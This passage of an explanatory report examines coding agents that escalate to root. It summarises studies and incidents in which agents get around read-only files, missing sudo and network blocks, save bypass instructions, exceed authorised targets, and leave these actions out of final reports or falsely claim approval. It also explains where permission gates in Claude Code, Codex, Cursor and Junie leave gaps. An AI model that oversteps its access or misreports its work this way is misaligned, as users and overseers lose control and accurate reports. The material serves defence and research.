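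A careful agent should give some of this advice, because telling the user which command would grant access, without running it, leaves the decision with a person. The researchers don't apply the label to an agent that only reports a lack of permission, but they give at least a medium rating to one that adds a concrete sudo command. The advice can be bad, for instance if it makes a confidential file readable by every account. But giving it is not self-escalation, even though it counts toward the 64.85%.

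GPT-5 received the label for disclosing private content 45 times in the protected-file scenario (arithmetic). The label applies even when the agent reveals a protected value only to the user who asked for it, so in many of those runs the agent may just have been answering the user's question.

Agents also changed access controls, or tried to, 8 times with the unreadable file and 5 times with the protected one (calculated figures). Magentic-One accounted for 10 of the 13 cases and HAL for the other 3. These cases are the closest the experiment comes to unrequested changes. If an agent gives other accounts access to a file, they keep that access after the task ends, whereas reading the file once with sudo doesn't change its permissions.

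Across all models, agents' final reports omitted 41.0% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they had successfully carried out. GPT-5 reported 74.2% of the behaviours it carried out, compared with 41.6% for GPT-5.2 and 44.0% for GPT-5.4. These figures cover every category, so the rate for sudo alone could be higher or lower. Even so, a final report that doesn't mention root is poor evidence that the agent didn't use it.

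### Reasoning effort, persistence and Claude Code

Jha and colleagues varied GPT-5's effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from minimal to high. Privilege escalation generally became more frequent as effort increased, and meltdowns occurred at every setting. The trend is tentative because the smaller sets of runs work out to only nine per local scenario in each harness. Model capability had a less clear effect on escalation. Five of the thirteen behaviours became more frequent with every step up in model generation and size, but privilege escalation was not one of them.

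Runs with meltdowns were also longer than runs without them, so a simple precaution might be to stop the agent after a set number of steps. In the researchers' analysis, a limit of ten steps would have prevented 20.0% of the meltdowns and cut short 10.6% of the successful runs without errors. A limit of three would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but interrupted about half of the successful runs. A step limit is a crude safeguard because an agent can call sudo in its second command.

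The Claude Code pilot tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four scenarios, which included the protected file but not the unreadable file or the missing dependency. Half of the 80 runs used `/goal` mode, in which the agent persists until it reaches a goal set by the user. Medium- or high-severity behaviour appeared in 53 of the 80 runs. `/goal` mode raised the number of such behaviours from 39 to 52 and the number that succeeded from 26 to 35. Opus 4.8 left 32% of these behaviours out of its final reports, a lower share than the average for the other models.

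Only 20 of the 80 runs (a calculated figure) involved the protected file, and the totals combine all kinds of behaviour, so the pilot gives little information about Claude Code's use of sudo. It does show that the general pattern also occurs outside OpenAI's models, and that telling an agent to persist can increase unsafe behaviour.

Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound on what can happen in real use, because they tested only seven errors, one at a time. That is fair for the variety of behaviour, but the 64.85% rate could be lower in ordinary use, since every run behind that figure contained an error and many ordinary sessions don't. The two scenarios with many escalations were also file-reading tasks, in which an agent can use sudo to get the answer directly, whereas it can deal with a broken compiler in several ways, some of which don't need root.

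### Other measurements of overreach

The rate of escalation in daily use depends on how often something blocks the agent as well as on how it responds:

share of sessions with an escalation ≈ share with a barrier × share of those in which the agent escalates.

The Cornell experiment is relevant to the last term. In two other studies that also put a barrier in front of the agent, agents got around it even more often.

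In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue each one by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Some used sudo, but the count includes every attempt to make the file writable or to write to it another way, and users can often change the permissions on their own files without root.

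Because a read-only error can look like a fault that needs repair, Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project instruction that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to bypass the restriction, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it tried commands with sudo, then acknowledged the rule and looked for a way around it. In another, it changed the file's permissions, reread the rule and then left the file alone.

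The simulation was convincing enough that only 5 of the 900 sessions across all scenarios contained any sign that the agent suspected a test, and no agent said so outright. But the second model invented the results of the commands, so the agents weren't working in a real harness. A model from the DeepSeek family wrote and judged the continuations, which could bias the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

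*Door's Locked, Try the Window* (Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer, 2026) tested the real Claude Code and Codex CLI on tasks that an agent could complete only by getting around a read-only file. When the source code was locked, the agents got around the lock in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Nearly all runs began with standard commands for gaining access, which the set-up blocked. Telling the agent not to edit read-only files left the rate at 100% for both Claude models, but telling it to stop and report the problem reduced the rate to zero. The wording of a rule evidently matters, although these models were older than those in Lim and Neo's test.

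Rates are much lower when nothing in the task blocks the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless tasks that they could complete without going beyond the request. In one task, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder that contains junk and the only copy of some production credentials. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs when paired with three shared models. OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs.

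These headline rates combine all kinds of overreach, including running sudo, deleting files and reading credentials. The researchers used fixed rules, not a model, to flag overeager runs. A human check of 50 runs found that the rules had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms.

In a pilot set of 76 tasks, agents overreached less often when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. Leaving that statement out raised the rate from zero to 17.1% for Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the full benchmark, where the tasks varied in several other ways at once, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so such a statement probably helps less in general than the pilot results suggest.

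In *SNARE*, a later test by the same group, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The test directs more runs towards the kinds of task that have already caused overreach and adds mild pressure to the prompt or the files, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. The harness explained 56.1% of the variation between combinations of harness and model, and the model explained 20.8%. That agrees with the Cornell results for GPT-5, but there is no stable ranking of harnesses. OpenHands, the most restrained agent in the earlier benchmark, had the highest rate in *SNARE*, 57.2%, when it ran the model GLM-5.

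Records of real work also suggest that visible overreach is uncommon. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had acted beyond the stated scope in 10.20% of these episodes, or about 1,644, so at most about 8% of sessions contained one. The share was lower among command-line agents, at 7.80%. Violations of an explicit constraint were more common, at 38.33% of all episodes, but many concerned matters such as coding style. Most episodes (90.50%) wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system.

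Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that, of 8,600 real sessions, about 2% involved severe monitor evasion and about 2% involved severe misrepresentation of success. In some cases, agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval. Both categories involve an agent exceeding its authority or hiding what it did, though neither is about root access.

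Model developers describe similar behaviour in their own reports but give no comparable rate. As Lim and Neo summarise them, Anthropic reports "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions when it meets minor issues or an ambiguous request. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal use.

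Agents can escalate often when they hit a barrier and still escalate rarely in daily work, because most sessions may never hit a barrier that root would remove. None of these studies measured how often sessions do. The figures from real sessions also probably miss some escalations, because Tang and colleagues could count an episode only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation, which a developer couldn't do if the agent never mentioned the sudo command.

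## Why agents reach for elevated privileges

A sudo command in a log doesn't show why the agent ran it. The agent may have copied it from an error message, or training may have taught the model to finish tasks by almost any means. It may have assumed that it could use whatever the account allowed. It may have misdiagnosed the problem, or sought root because root is useful for nearly everything. Several of these causes can apply at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, rewriting an error message helps with agents that copy commands from it, but does little to stop agents that have learned to finish tasks by almost any means.

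### Copying the printed remedy

A language model generates likely continuations of the text it is given, which for a coding agent includes the latest error. In the manuals and forum threads used to train models, the command that fixed an error often comes right after it, so the two sudo commands at the end of Homebrew's message are a likely continuation.

Some instructions include sudo for convenience. In *Adding sudo to commands for consistency*, Némoz Saint-Dizier (2025) proposed putting sudo in front of some commands in a GitLab project "so we can just copy and paste". A model trained on many such instructions may learn to add sudo whether or not a command needs it.

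If agents copy published commands, theirs should closely match the originals, including any mistakes. The command ChatGPT gave the Mac user was identical to Homebrew's deletion command. But Apple documents the same command for uninstalling the tools, so we can't tell from the match where ChatGPT got it.

Published advice also varies. Inventive HQ's *Fix "EACCES"* recommends fixing a permission error during an npm install of Codex by moving npm's global folder out of root-owned directories, without sudo. A model could just as well copy this advice.

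The Cornell experiment suggests that copying remedies from error messages only partly explains why agents escalate. A "permission denied" error normally contains no remedy to copy, yet GPT-5 still escalated when it could not read a file, and it did so far more often in some harnesses than in others. The instructions that each harness adds to the prompt may explain this difference, but the error message cannot explain it.

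### Rewards for finishing the task

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In coding, the score may depend only on whether a set of tests passes. In that case, an agent that replaces the system compiler along the way gets the same score as one that edits a single line.

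A simple model shows how this favours persistence. Suppose an agent is stuck and can either continue or stop and report the problem. Continuing has the higher expected score when

p × R − q × c > r,

where p is the chance that continuing finishes the task, R is the reward for finishing, q is the chance of a harmful side effect, c is the penalty for it and r is the reward for an honest report. A grader that ignores side effects sets c to zero, and one that gives no credit for reporting sets r to zero. Continuing then scores better on average even if it succeeds one time in a hundred. If an honest report earned 30% of the full reward, continuing would need a better than 30% chance of success. The model doesn't have to do this calculation, because training strengthens whichever behaviour scored better.

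Jha and colleagues favour this explanation. They write that agents "appear to be optimized for helpfulness and task completion" without enough constraint on how they recover from errors, and they propose training agents to stop gracefully when something blocks a task. They infer this from the agents' behaviour and did not examine the models' training. The pattern of escalation fits their explanation, since GPT-5 escalated often when only a protected value would satisfy the user and never when a report of the failure was enough. But in the second case, root access could not have supplied the missing dependency, which is another, simpler explanation for the difference.

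In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and Codex according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

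GPT-6.1 Astra improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but it also overstepped more often. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a model "hits friction". If training rewards persistence, a model that gives up less often may also overstep more often.

However, one model is not enough to establish the cause. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that OpenAI still plans to investigate what made the model worse. The published accounts don't mention sudo or a grader that overlooked side effects.

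OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the better alignment of the earlier GPT-6 Astra to changes that ranged from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI evidently considers grading part of the solution, but it changed several things together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the grading contributed.

### Treating access as permission

An agent runs in the user's account with the user's permissions. If sudo doesn't require a password and the prompt doesn't forbid using it, the agent has little indication that it shouldn't act as root. The user may have set up passwordless sudo years earlier for an unrelated purpose.

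If this explanation is right, a clear prohibition should stop the behaviour, and it often does. In Lim and Neo's simulated sessions, a project instruction stopped two of the three models from bypassing a read-only file, and the third tried to do so much less often.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It did so, for instance, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second reason is close to treating access as permission, but it doesn't fit some tests in which the model continued even after the instructions had put everything not listed as in scope off limits.

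Agents also look for access that they don't have. In May 2026, thunderbong posted *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC* on the forum Hacker News, sharing a user's report that Codex had got around the lack of sudo on their machine. An agent that used only the access its account offered would have reported the problem if sudo didn't work.

A commenter in the same thread recalled a coding assistant, probably Copilot, reasoning that the user had "forgotten to give me the correct permissions" and then changing its own configuration so that it could read files outside its workspace. This is one person's recollection, but an agent could plausibly make the mistake of assuming that the user wants the task done and that the restriction is an oversight. A missing permission is easier to mistake for an oversight than a prohibition in the prompt is.

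### Misdiagnosing the fault

Suppose a build fails because one project has the wrong path to a header file, which a single edit would fix. An agent that concludes the whole compiler installation is broken will look for a way to reinstall it, and on a Mac, deleting the old copy requires root. If the build fails again afterwards, the agent may decide the fault is in Homebrew or the operating system and try to fix that next.

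Jha and colleagues published a run in which an agent got around a restriction because it had misdiagnosed an error. They asked Claude Code to analyse a data file at a public web address. The file had never existed, and the address returned a "not found" error. The agent examined the network settings, tested other sites and concluded that a network block was causing the error. It stopped at first and recorded its findings in the project's memory, a set of notes that later sessions can read. When `/goal` mode prompted it to continue, it got around the block, saved instructions for doing so in the same notes and kept searching for the file. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

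In a trial run during preparation for the experiment, a GPT-5.2 agent looked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. Most people would take the error to mean that the address was wrong, but the agent went on to read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories, including a safety benchmark that contained requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

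Errors made runs two to three times as long, and a run with any medium- or high-severity behaviour had two such behaviours on average. Agents that keep searching have more chances to do something unsafe. But a persistent agent with a correct diagnosis also has long runs, so length alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. A ten-step limit would also have failed to prevent most meltdowns, which suggests that many happen before a long series of failed repairs.

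Misdiagnosis also cannot explain why agents escalated at the protected file, because that file did require higher privileges. It better explains why an agent would reinstall a working compiler. Once the agent has chosen that repair, it needs root because installing a compiler normally requires it.

### Root as a means to many goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a more general argument "instrumental convergence". Capable agents with very different final goals would tend to seek many of the same things, such as money, information, continued operation and freedom to act, because these are useful for almost any goal. Even without malice or a love of power, an agent whose only goal is a working build has a reason to get root, since root removes obstacles.

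Reinforcement learning could produce the same tendency without deliberate planning. If extra access helped a model finish thousands of different tasks and graders never penalised it, the model might learn to obtain access early and keep it.

An agent with this tendency would sometimes acquire root before anything blocked it, take more access than the job required, or keep that access for later. In the Cornell data, the bypass instructions saved during the Claude Code run come closest to this, since they left future agents a way past the block. Saving them could also have been ordinary note-taking, which is the purpose of the project memory.

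The agents did almost nothing unsafe in runs without errors, which counts against this explanation. If they valued access for its general usefulness, some would probably have sought it even when no error blocked them. But the tasks were short, and an agent that expects to finish in a few steps gains little from root access. The result is therefore better evidence about current agents on small tasks than about the capable planners with long-term goals that Bostrom's argument concerns.

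A single sudo command at a barrier is weak evidence either way, because agents with quite ordinary motives run it too. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

new odds = old odds × P(sudo | general pursuit of access) / P(sudo | need for this file only).

The numbers in this example are invented. If an agent with a general tendency to seek access would use sudo on a protected file in 90% of runs, and an agent that only needs the file would do so in 60%, then seeing one sudo command multiplies the odds that an agent has the general tendency by 1.5. With starting odds of 1 to 20, the probability rises from about 5% to 7%. If the first kind of agent would acquire root when nothing is blocking it in 20% of runs, and the second kind in 1%, then seeing an agent do this multiplies the same starting odds by 20 and raises the probability from about 5% to 50%.

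### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A researcher could compare the explanations on one Mac with outdated Command Line Tools, an update available and passwordless sudo. The agent is asked to install a Homebrew package that must be compiled. Each row below changes only one thing.

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied remedy | Replace the deletion command in the error message with the update command | The agent runs the update instead |
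| Rewards for finishing | Tell the agent that an accurate report of the obstacle counts as success | The agent reports and stops |
| Access treated as permission | Add a rule against using sudo | The agent obeys and doesn't look for another route to root |
| Wrong diagnosis | State the exact fault and the version required | The agent chooses a smaller repair |
| Root as a means to many goals | Remove the error | The agent acquires or keeps root anyway |

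Some of these results would be ambiguous. A rule against sudo should reduce its use under almost any explanation, so the agent's next action is the informative part. The second row changes only the wording of the prompt, and an agent might comply regardless of what its training had rewarded. A developer could run a better test by training two copies of a model, only one of them with a grader that penalises side effects, and comparing how often each escalates its privileges.

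Ordinary logs can also help explain why an agent used sudo. If the agent runs a sudo command directly after an error message that contains it, copying is the most likely explanation. If the command comes after several failed repairs, the agent's earlier statements about the fault may show whether the agent had misdiagnosed it.

### More capable models

Greater capability has not eliminated the problem, and measurements of recent OpenAI models are mixed. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra also received about half as many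 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

AISI found the reverse in its cybersecurity simulations. Eastern Eye reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have affected the model's behaviour. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the zero rate in OpenAI's evaluation doesn't hold in every setting.

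GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had built to complete harder tasks with less help, did worse on scope than its predecessor. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did reach users. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who doesn't hear about an obstacle may never ask how the agent got past it.

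None of these tests counted sudo commands, and their figures can't be used to estimate how often a given model would delete a compiler. They do show that a newer model can be better at finishing a task but worse at staying within its scope. OpenAI noticed this before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it had tested for it.

### Who is responsible

Commenters in the Hacker News thread on the Codex report argued about who was to blame. Some held the user responsible, because the software Codex had exploited comes with a warning about the access it gives. Others replied that nobody can be an expert on everything they install. One had worked with senior engineers who read the warning and still did not understand what they were allowing. Another wanted changes to the software rather than the models. One commenter loves it when agents do such things and doesn't want anyone to weaken them.

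The argument for blaming the user is strongest when the user gave the agent root on purpose. Burke wrote his wrapper because copying sudo commands back and forth "gets old fast", although he agrees there is good reason for Claude Code not to have root by default. He had weighed the risk, and he used disposable machines and kept a log. Amazon defended Kiro by saying that an engineer's permissions were too broad, which also blames the configuration. That argument is less convincing when a developer set up passwordless sudo for some other purpose and then installed an agent.

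Harness makers can protect users who never open the settings. In April 2025, Bolin changed a script that runs Codex in a container, removing sudo access from the container's ordinary user (*fix*, 2025). The user had been given that access to run a single privileged script that set up the firewall. According to OpenAI, Codex now runs local commands in a constrained environment by default and asks for approval when a task has to go beyond it. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that they "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions", because OpenAI also enforces limits. Vendors therefore share responsibility for the results of permissive defaults, but they have a better defence when a user has switched the limits off.

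Neither argument excuses the model's choice. One commenter in the thunderbong thread pointed out that a typical Linux workstation offers many ways to get root, and that agents "shouldn't be using any of them unprompted". Another recalled using the same route as a new employee to get root on a shared build server that was configured just as loosely, but he had first asked his manager, who agreed.

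OpenAI seems to accept this for its own models. It calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. The commenters agreed that the agent had done the wrong thing, but disagreed about whether "misalignment" is the right word when an agent is trying to do what the user asked. One thought the word gave the wrong impression of such an error, while another answered that AI companies' alignment teams work on exactly this kind of problem.

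The people who set the task can contribute too. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests* reports AISI's finding that agents took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, and that the set-up of some tasks made the goal difficult or impossible to reach. In the same article, the lawyer Everett Lupton argues that a person cannot follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions quickly. He wants companies to restrict access, keep detailed logs and automatically shut down agents that behave unusually.

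Lupton's point supports enforced limits even if the model is mostly to blame. A user can check a machine's sudo policy before starting an agent, but has no comparable way to check the model's judgement. OpenAI can run tests that users cannot, and those tests led it to withhold a model it had been weeks from releasing.

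## How a command gate decides whether sudo may run

A command gate is the first enforced limit an agent's sudo command meets. It compares the command with rules that people wrote in advance, so the result doesn't depend on why the agent is requesting root access. By contrast, instructions in a prompt affect what Claude tries to do but not what the harness allows, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation.

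### The order of checks in Claude Code

Anthropic sets out the order of checks for its Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on top of Claude Code, in documentation that covers versions up to at least 2.1.302. A shell command goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code receives the whole command as text.
2. It runs the user's hooks, which can read the full text. A hook can refuse the call, demand a prompt or approve the call.
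3. For the rules, it splits a compound command into its parts and strips certain wrappers from each part. A wrapper is a program such as `timeout`, which runs another command.
4. If any part matches a deny rule, Claude Code refuses the call.
5. If any part matches an ask rule, it requests approval.
6. It applies the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. The ordinary mode, Manual, changes nothing here, but `bypassPermissions` approves nearly every call that gets this far.
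7. If each part matches an allow rule or is on a built-in list of read-only commands, Claude Code runs the call.
8. If nothing has decided the matter, it asks the user. In `dontAsk` mode it refuses instead.

Claude Code splits the command because one tool call can contain several. It treats `&&`, `||`, `;`, pipes and line breaks as boundaries, so a rule that allows tests doesn't also allow whatever the agent adds after them. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside loops and subshells. For the rules, this amounts to

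decision for the call = strictest decision for any part, where deny > ask > allow.

A narrow allow rule doesn't override a broad deny rule. If a user denies all sudo commands and allows `sudo apt-get install jq`, Claude Code still refuses to install jq. This may surprise an administrator who knows sudo's own policy file, where the last matching entry applies. To permit one sudo command and stop the rest, the user has to leave sudo off the deny list and rely on ask rules, prompts or a hook.

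Sudo also runs another command, but it isn't among the wrappers that Claude Code strips, so by Anthropic's description a rule about `rm` doesn't cover a command that starts with `sudo`. A user who wants to restrict root access needs a rule for sudo itself, such as `Bash(sudo *)`. This separation is useful for allow rules, because permission to run a program doesn't include permission to run it as root.

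Claude Code prompts the user in most unclear cases, such as when it can't fully parse a command. It always prompts if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. A deny rule still matches if the agent sets a variable in front of the command, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of harmless ones.

Hooks can tighten the rules but not loosen them. A hook that exits with code 2 stops the call before Claude Code checks any rule, while a hook that approves a call can't override a deny or ask rule. Mods, a type of add-on that plugins can contain, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

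### The Command Line Tools command, part by part

Suppose a developer denies sudo, allows the project's tests and leaves everything else to Manual mode, which asks about commands that no rule covers:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(sudo *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
  }
}
```

The agent meets Homebrew's error about outdated tools and proposes the deletion and the reinstallation in one call:

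```
sudo rm -rf /Library/Developer/CommandLineTools; xcode-select --install
```

Claude Code splits this call into two commands at the semicolon. The first matches the deny rule. The second matches no rule and would cause a prompt if the agent had sent it alone. Because deny outranks ask, Claude Code refuses the whole call without a prompt. Neither command runs, so the old tools are still there.

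The agent may then propose `xcode-select --install` by itself. If the developer approves, macOS may only report that the tools are already installed, which doesn't fix the build but does no damage.

If the developer moves the sudo rule from deny to ask, both parts need approval and the prompt covers the whole line. Answering "Yes" runs both commands, so the developer can't approve just the reinstallation. They can answer "No" with a comment, such as a request to look for an update first. Claude Code passes the comment to Claude as the reason for the refusal, and Claude continues working. A "No" without a comment ends the turn if the prompt came from the main conversation.

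The deletion can still fail after approval. sudo may fail if it has no terminal to read the password from, and the shell then runs `xcode-select --install` anyway, because a semicolon lets the second command run even if the first fails.

In Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` mode approves most actions that would otherwise prompt the user, while `dontAsk` mode refuses them. The table applies the documented rules to the example.

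| Rule for sudo | Mode | `sudo rm -rf …` | `xcode-select --install` | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Manual | Deny | Ask | Refused, no prompt |
| Ask | Manual | Ask | Ask | One prompt for both |
| Deny | `bypassPermissions` | Deny | Allow | Refused, no prompt |
| Ask | `bypassPermissions` | Ask | Allow | One prompt for both |
| None | `bypassPermissions` | Allow | Allow | Runs without a prompt |
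| Ask | `dontAsk` | Deny | Deny | Refused, no prompt |

Manual mode always prompts the developer before sudo runs, even if they have written no rule for it. Switching to `bypassPermissions` removes that prompt unless the developer has written an ask rule for sudo. Without that rule, only a separate check on deletions of critical paths might still stop the command.

An explicit ask rule also helps in Manual mode. Some prompts offer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for each part of the command that needed approval. The saved rules apply to later sessions anywhere in the repository, so one hurried answer could let matching sudo commands run for months without another prompt. An ask rule prevents this because Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules.

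None of these rules helps if the user started the whole session as root, because the agent then doesn't need `sudo`. Anthropic has blocked the riskiest version of this on Linux and macOS, where Claude Code won't start in `bypassPermissions` mode as root or under sudo unless it detects a sandbox.

### The gates in Codex CLI, Cursor and Junie

Codex CLI relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs commands without a prompt by default, but in a sandbox where they can write only to the workspace, and it asks for approval before going beyond those limits. An attempt to delete something in `/Library` therefore leads to an approval request unless a rule already allows or blocks the command.

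OpenAI's *Rules* describes Codex's experimental rules for which commands may run outside the sandbox. Each rule contains the opening words of a command and a decision of `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies, as in Claude Code. If a rule omits the decision, Codex uses `allow`, so a rule containing only the pattern `["sudo"]` would let every matching sudo command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, which is probably the opposite of what its author wanted. The command `codex execpolicy check` shows the decision for a sample command before anyone relies on the rule.

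Codex splits a simple chain such as the one in the example into separate commands, so a rule that forbids sudo would stop the whole call. When a script uses more advanced shell features, Codex applies the rules to it as a single command. An allow rule for one harmless command therefore can't approve the rest of the script, but a rule that forbids a command may also fail to match it inside the script. In that case, the sandbox and the approval policy are left to limit the damage.

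Codex has also had a built-in check for dangerous commands. In *core*, iceweasel-oai (2025) explained that Codex would ask before running these, whatever the sandbox or approval policy, unless the user had explicitly approved them. The code treats sudo as a wrapper and checks the command after it. It would flag the deletion in the example for using `rm -rf`, not for running as root, and wouldn't flag installing a package with sudo.

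Cursor gives the decision to a model. Its recommended default since version 3.6, released on 29 May 2026, is Auto-review, described in Cursor's *Run Modes*. Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, and most others run in a sandbox. Privileged operations can't run there, so Cursor sends them to a classifier, a small model that allows or blocks each call. If a sandboxed command fails with a permission error, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox if the classifier allows it. A sudo command can therefore pass Cursor's gate without a person seeing it, although sudo may still require a password. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier sometimes allows calls it should block and blocks calls it should allow.

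JetBrains' coding agents, including Junie, by default ask before they run terminal commands, according to a support reply in *Disallow dangerous command in AI plugin*. Users can put commands on an allowlist or turn on Brave mode, which removes the prompts.

| Harness | Unlisted sudo command by default | Setting that removes prompts | Who can set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks the user | `bypassPermissions` | User, project, organisation |
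| Codex CLI | Asks before running it outside the sandbox | `--ask-for-approval never`, which can keep the sandbox; `--yolo`, which removes it too | User, trusted project, administrator |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Sends it to a classifier | Run Everything | User, project, team |
| Junie | Asks the user | Brave mode | User |

None of these defaults refuses sudo outright. Users who want that have to write the rule themselves.

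### Forbidden commands, permitted commands and hooks

The sample settings in UT Austin's slides deny sudo, forced git pushes and access to stored keys, and allow a few read-only commands. How well such a deny list protects the user depends on how the gate handles commands on neither list. If the gate requires approval for them, a person can still catch a mistake, but if it runs them automatically, it blocks only the commands on the deny list.

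UT Austin advises beginners against relying on a deny list while allowing all other shell commands, because the list can't stop a command it doesn't match. Anthropic documents a similar setup for people who want few interruptions, in which they allow all shell commands and write a hook to reject a few. This setup suits a disposable container better than a laptop with passwordless sudo.

Lists of forbidden commands also flag harmless ones. The first version of Codex's danger check flagged every `git reset`. McKinney's *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks (#11510)* later removed the git checks because they were blocking ordinary tasks, including a cautious form of forced push. It kept the checks for `rm` and for commands run through `sudo`.

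A list of permitted commands fails in the other direction, by interrupting harmless commands that nobody has listed. JetBrains shows how exact an entry can be with this regular expression for Junie:

```
^\Qgit diff \E[^\s;&|<>@$]*$
```

The pattern matches `git diff` with at most one argument, which may not contain spaces or characters that join commands or redirect output. Any longer command goes to the user for approval.

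The simplest way to handle sudo in a list of permitted commands is to leave it out. If a project regularly needs one command as root, the user can list that command in full. In Claude Code, a rule without an asterisk matches only that exact text, so `Bash(sudo apt-get install jq)` permits only that command.

A rule that allows a program can allow much more than the program's name suggests. For programs that run whatever command follows them, Anthropic advises users to name both the program and the inner command in the rule. A rule that allows `npm test` also allows every script in the test suite to run.

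A hook can make finer distinctions because it is a program. On the Mac in the example, a hook could block a command that deletes the Command Line Tools, ask the user before allowing an update to that one package, and approve a command that checks the installed version. The hook could also check the version before deciding. However, the user has to maintain the program, and a bug in it can make the gate allow or block the wrong command.

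The harness must also act on the hook's output. In *Hooks*, a bug report on Cursor 2.4.21, a user's hook returned "ask" for an `rm` command. Cursor displayed that result in its settings panel but ignored it. ragnoroct raised a similar problem in *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*. Cursor's staff confirmed that only "deny" worked for one type of hook and said they had an open ticket. Someone else in the thread added that Cursor treated empty output as permission. Cursor may have fixed these faults since, but a user should test a hook on a harmless command before trusting it with sudo.

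Combining the designs covers some of their weaknesses. OpenAI does this for its own engineers, according to its *running codex safely*, by allowing common harmless commands outside the sandbox and blocking or reviewing specific dangerous ones. On a personal computer, the gate could reasonably permit tests and read-only commands, deny sudo and ask about the rest.

### Why matching text leaves gaps

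The user cares about what a command does, but a rule checks only its text. The shell is a programming language, so the same effect can be written in many ways, and a pattern can cover the usual ones but not all of them. The effect also depends on things outside the text, such as the contents of a script or which program a name refers to on that machine.

Even if a gate read every script, it couldn't always determine whether running one would have a given effect. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, implies that no algorithm can do this for every program. A gate can still be safe by refusing whatever it can't analyse, but it will then refuse some harmless commands too.

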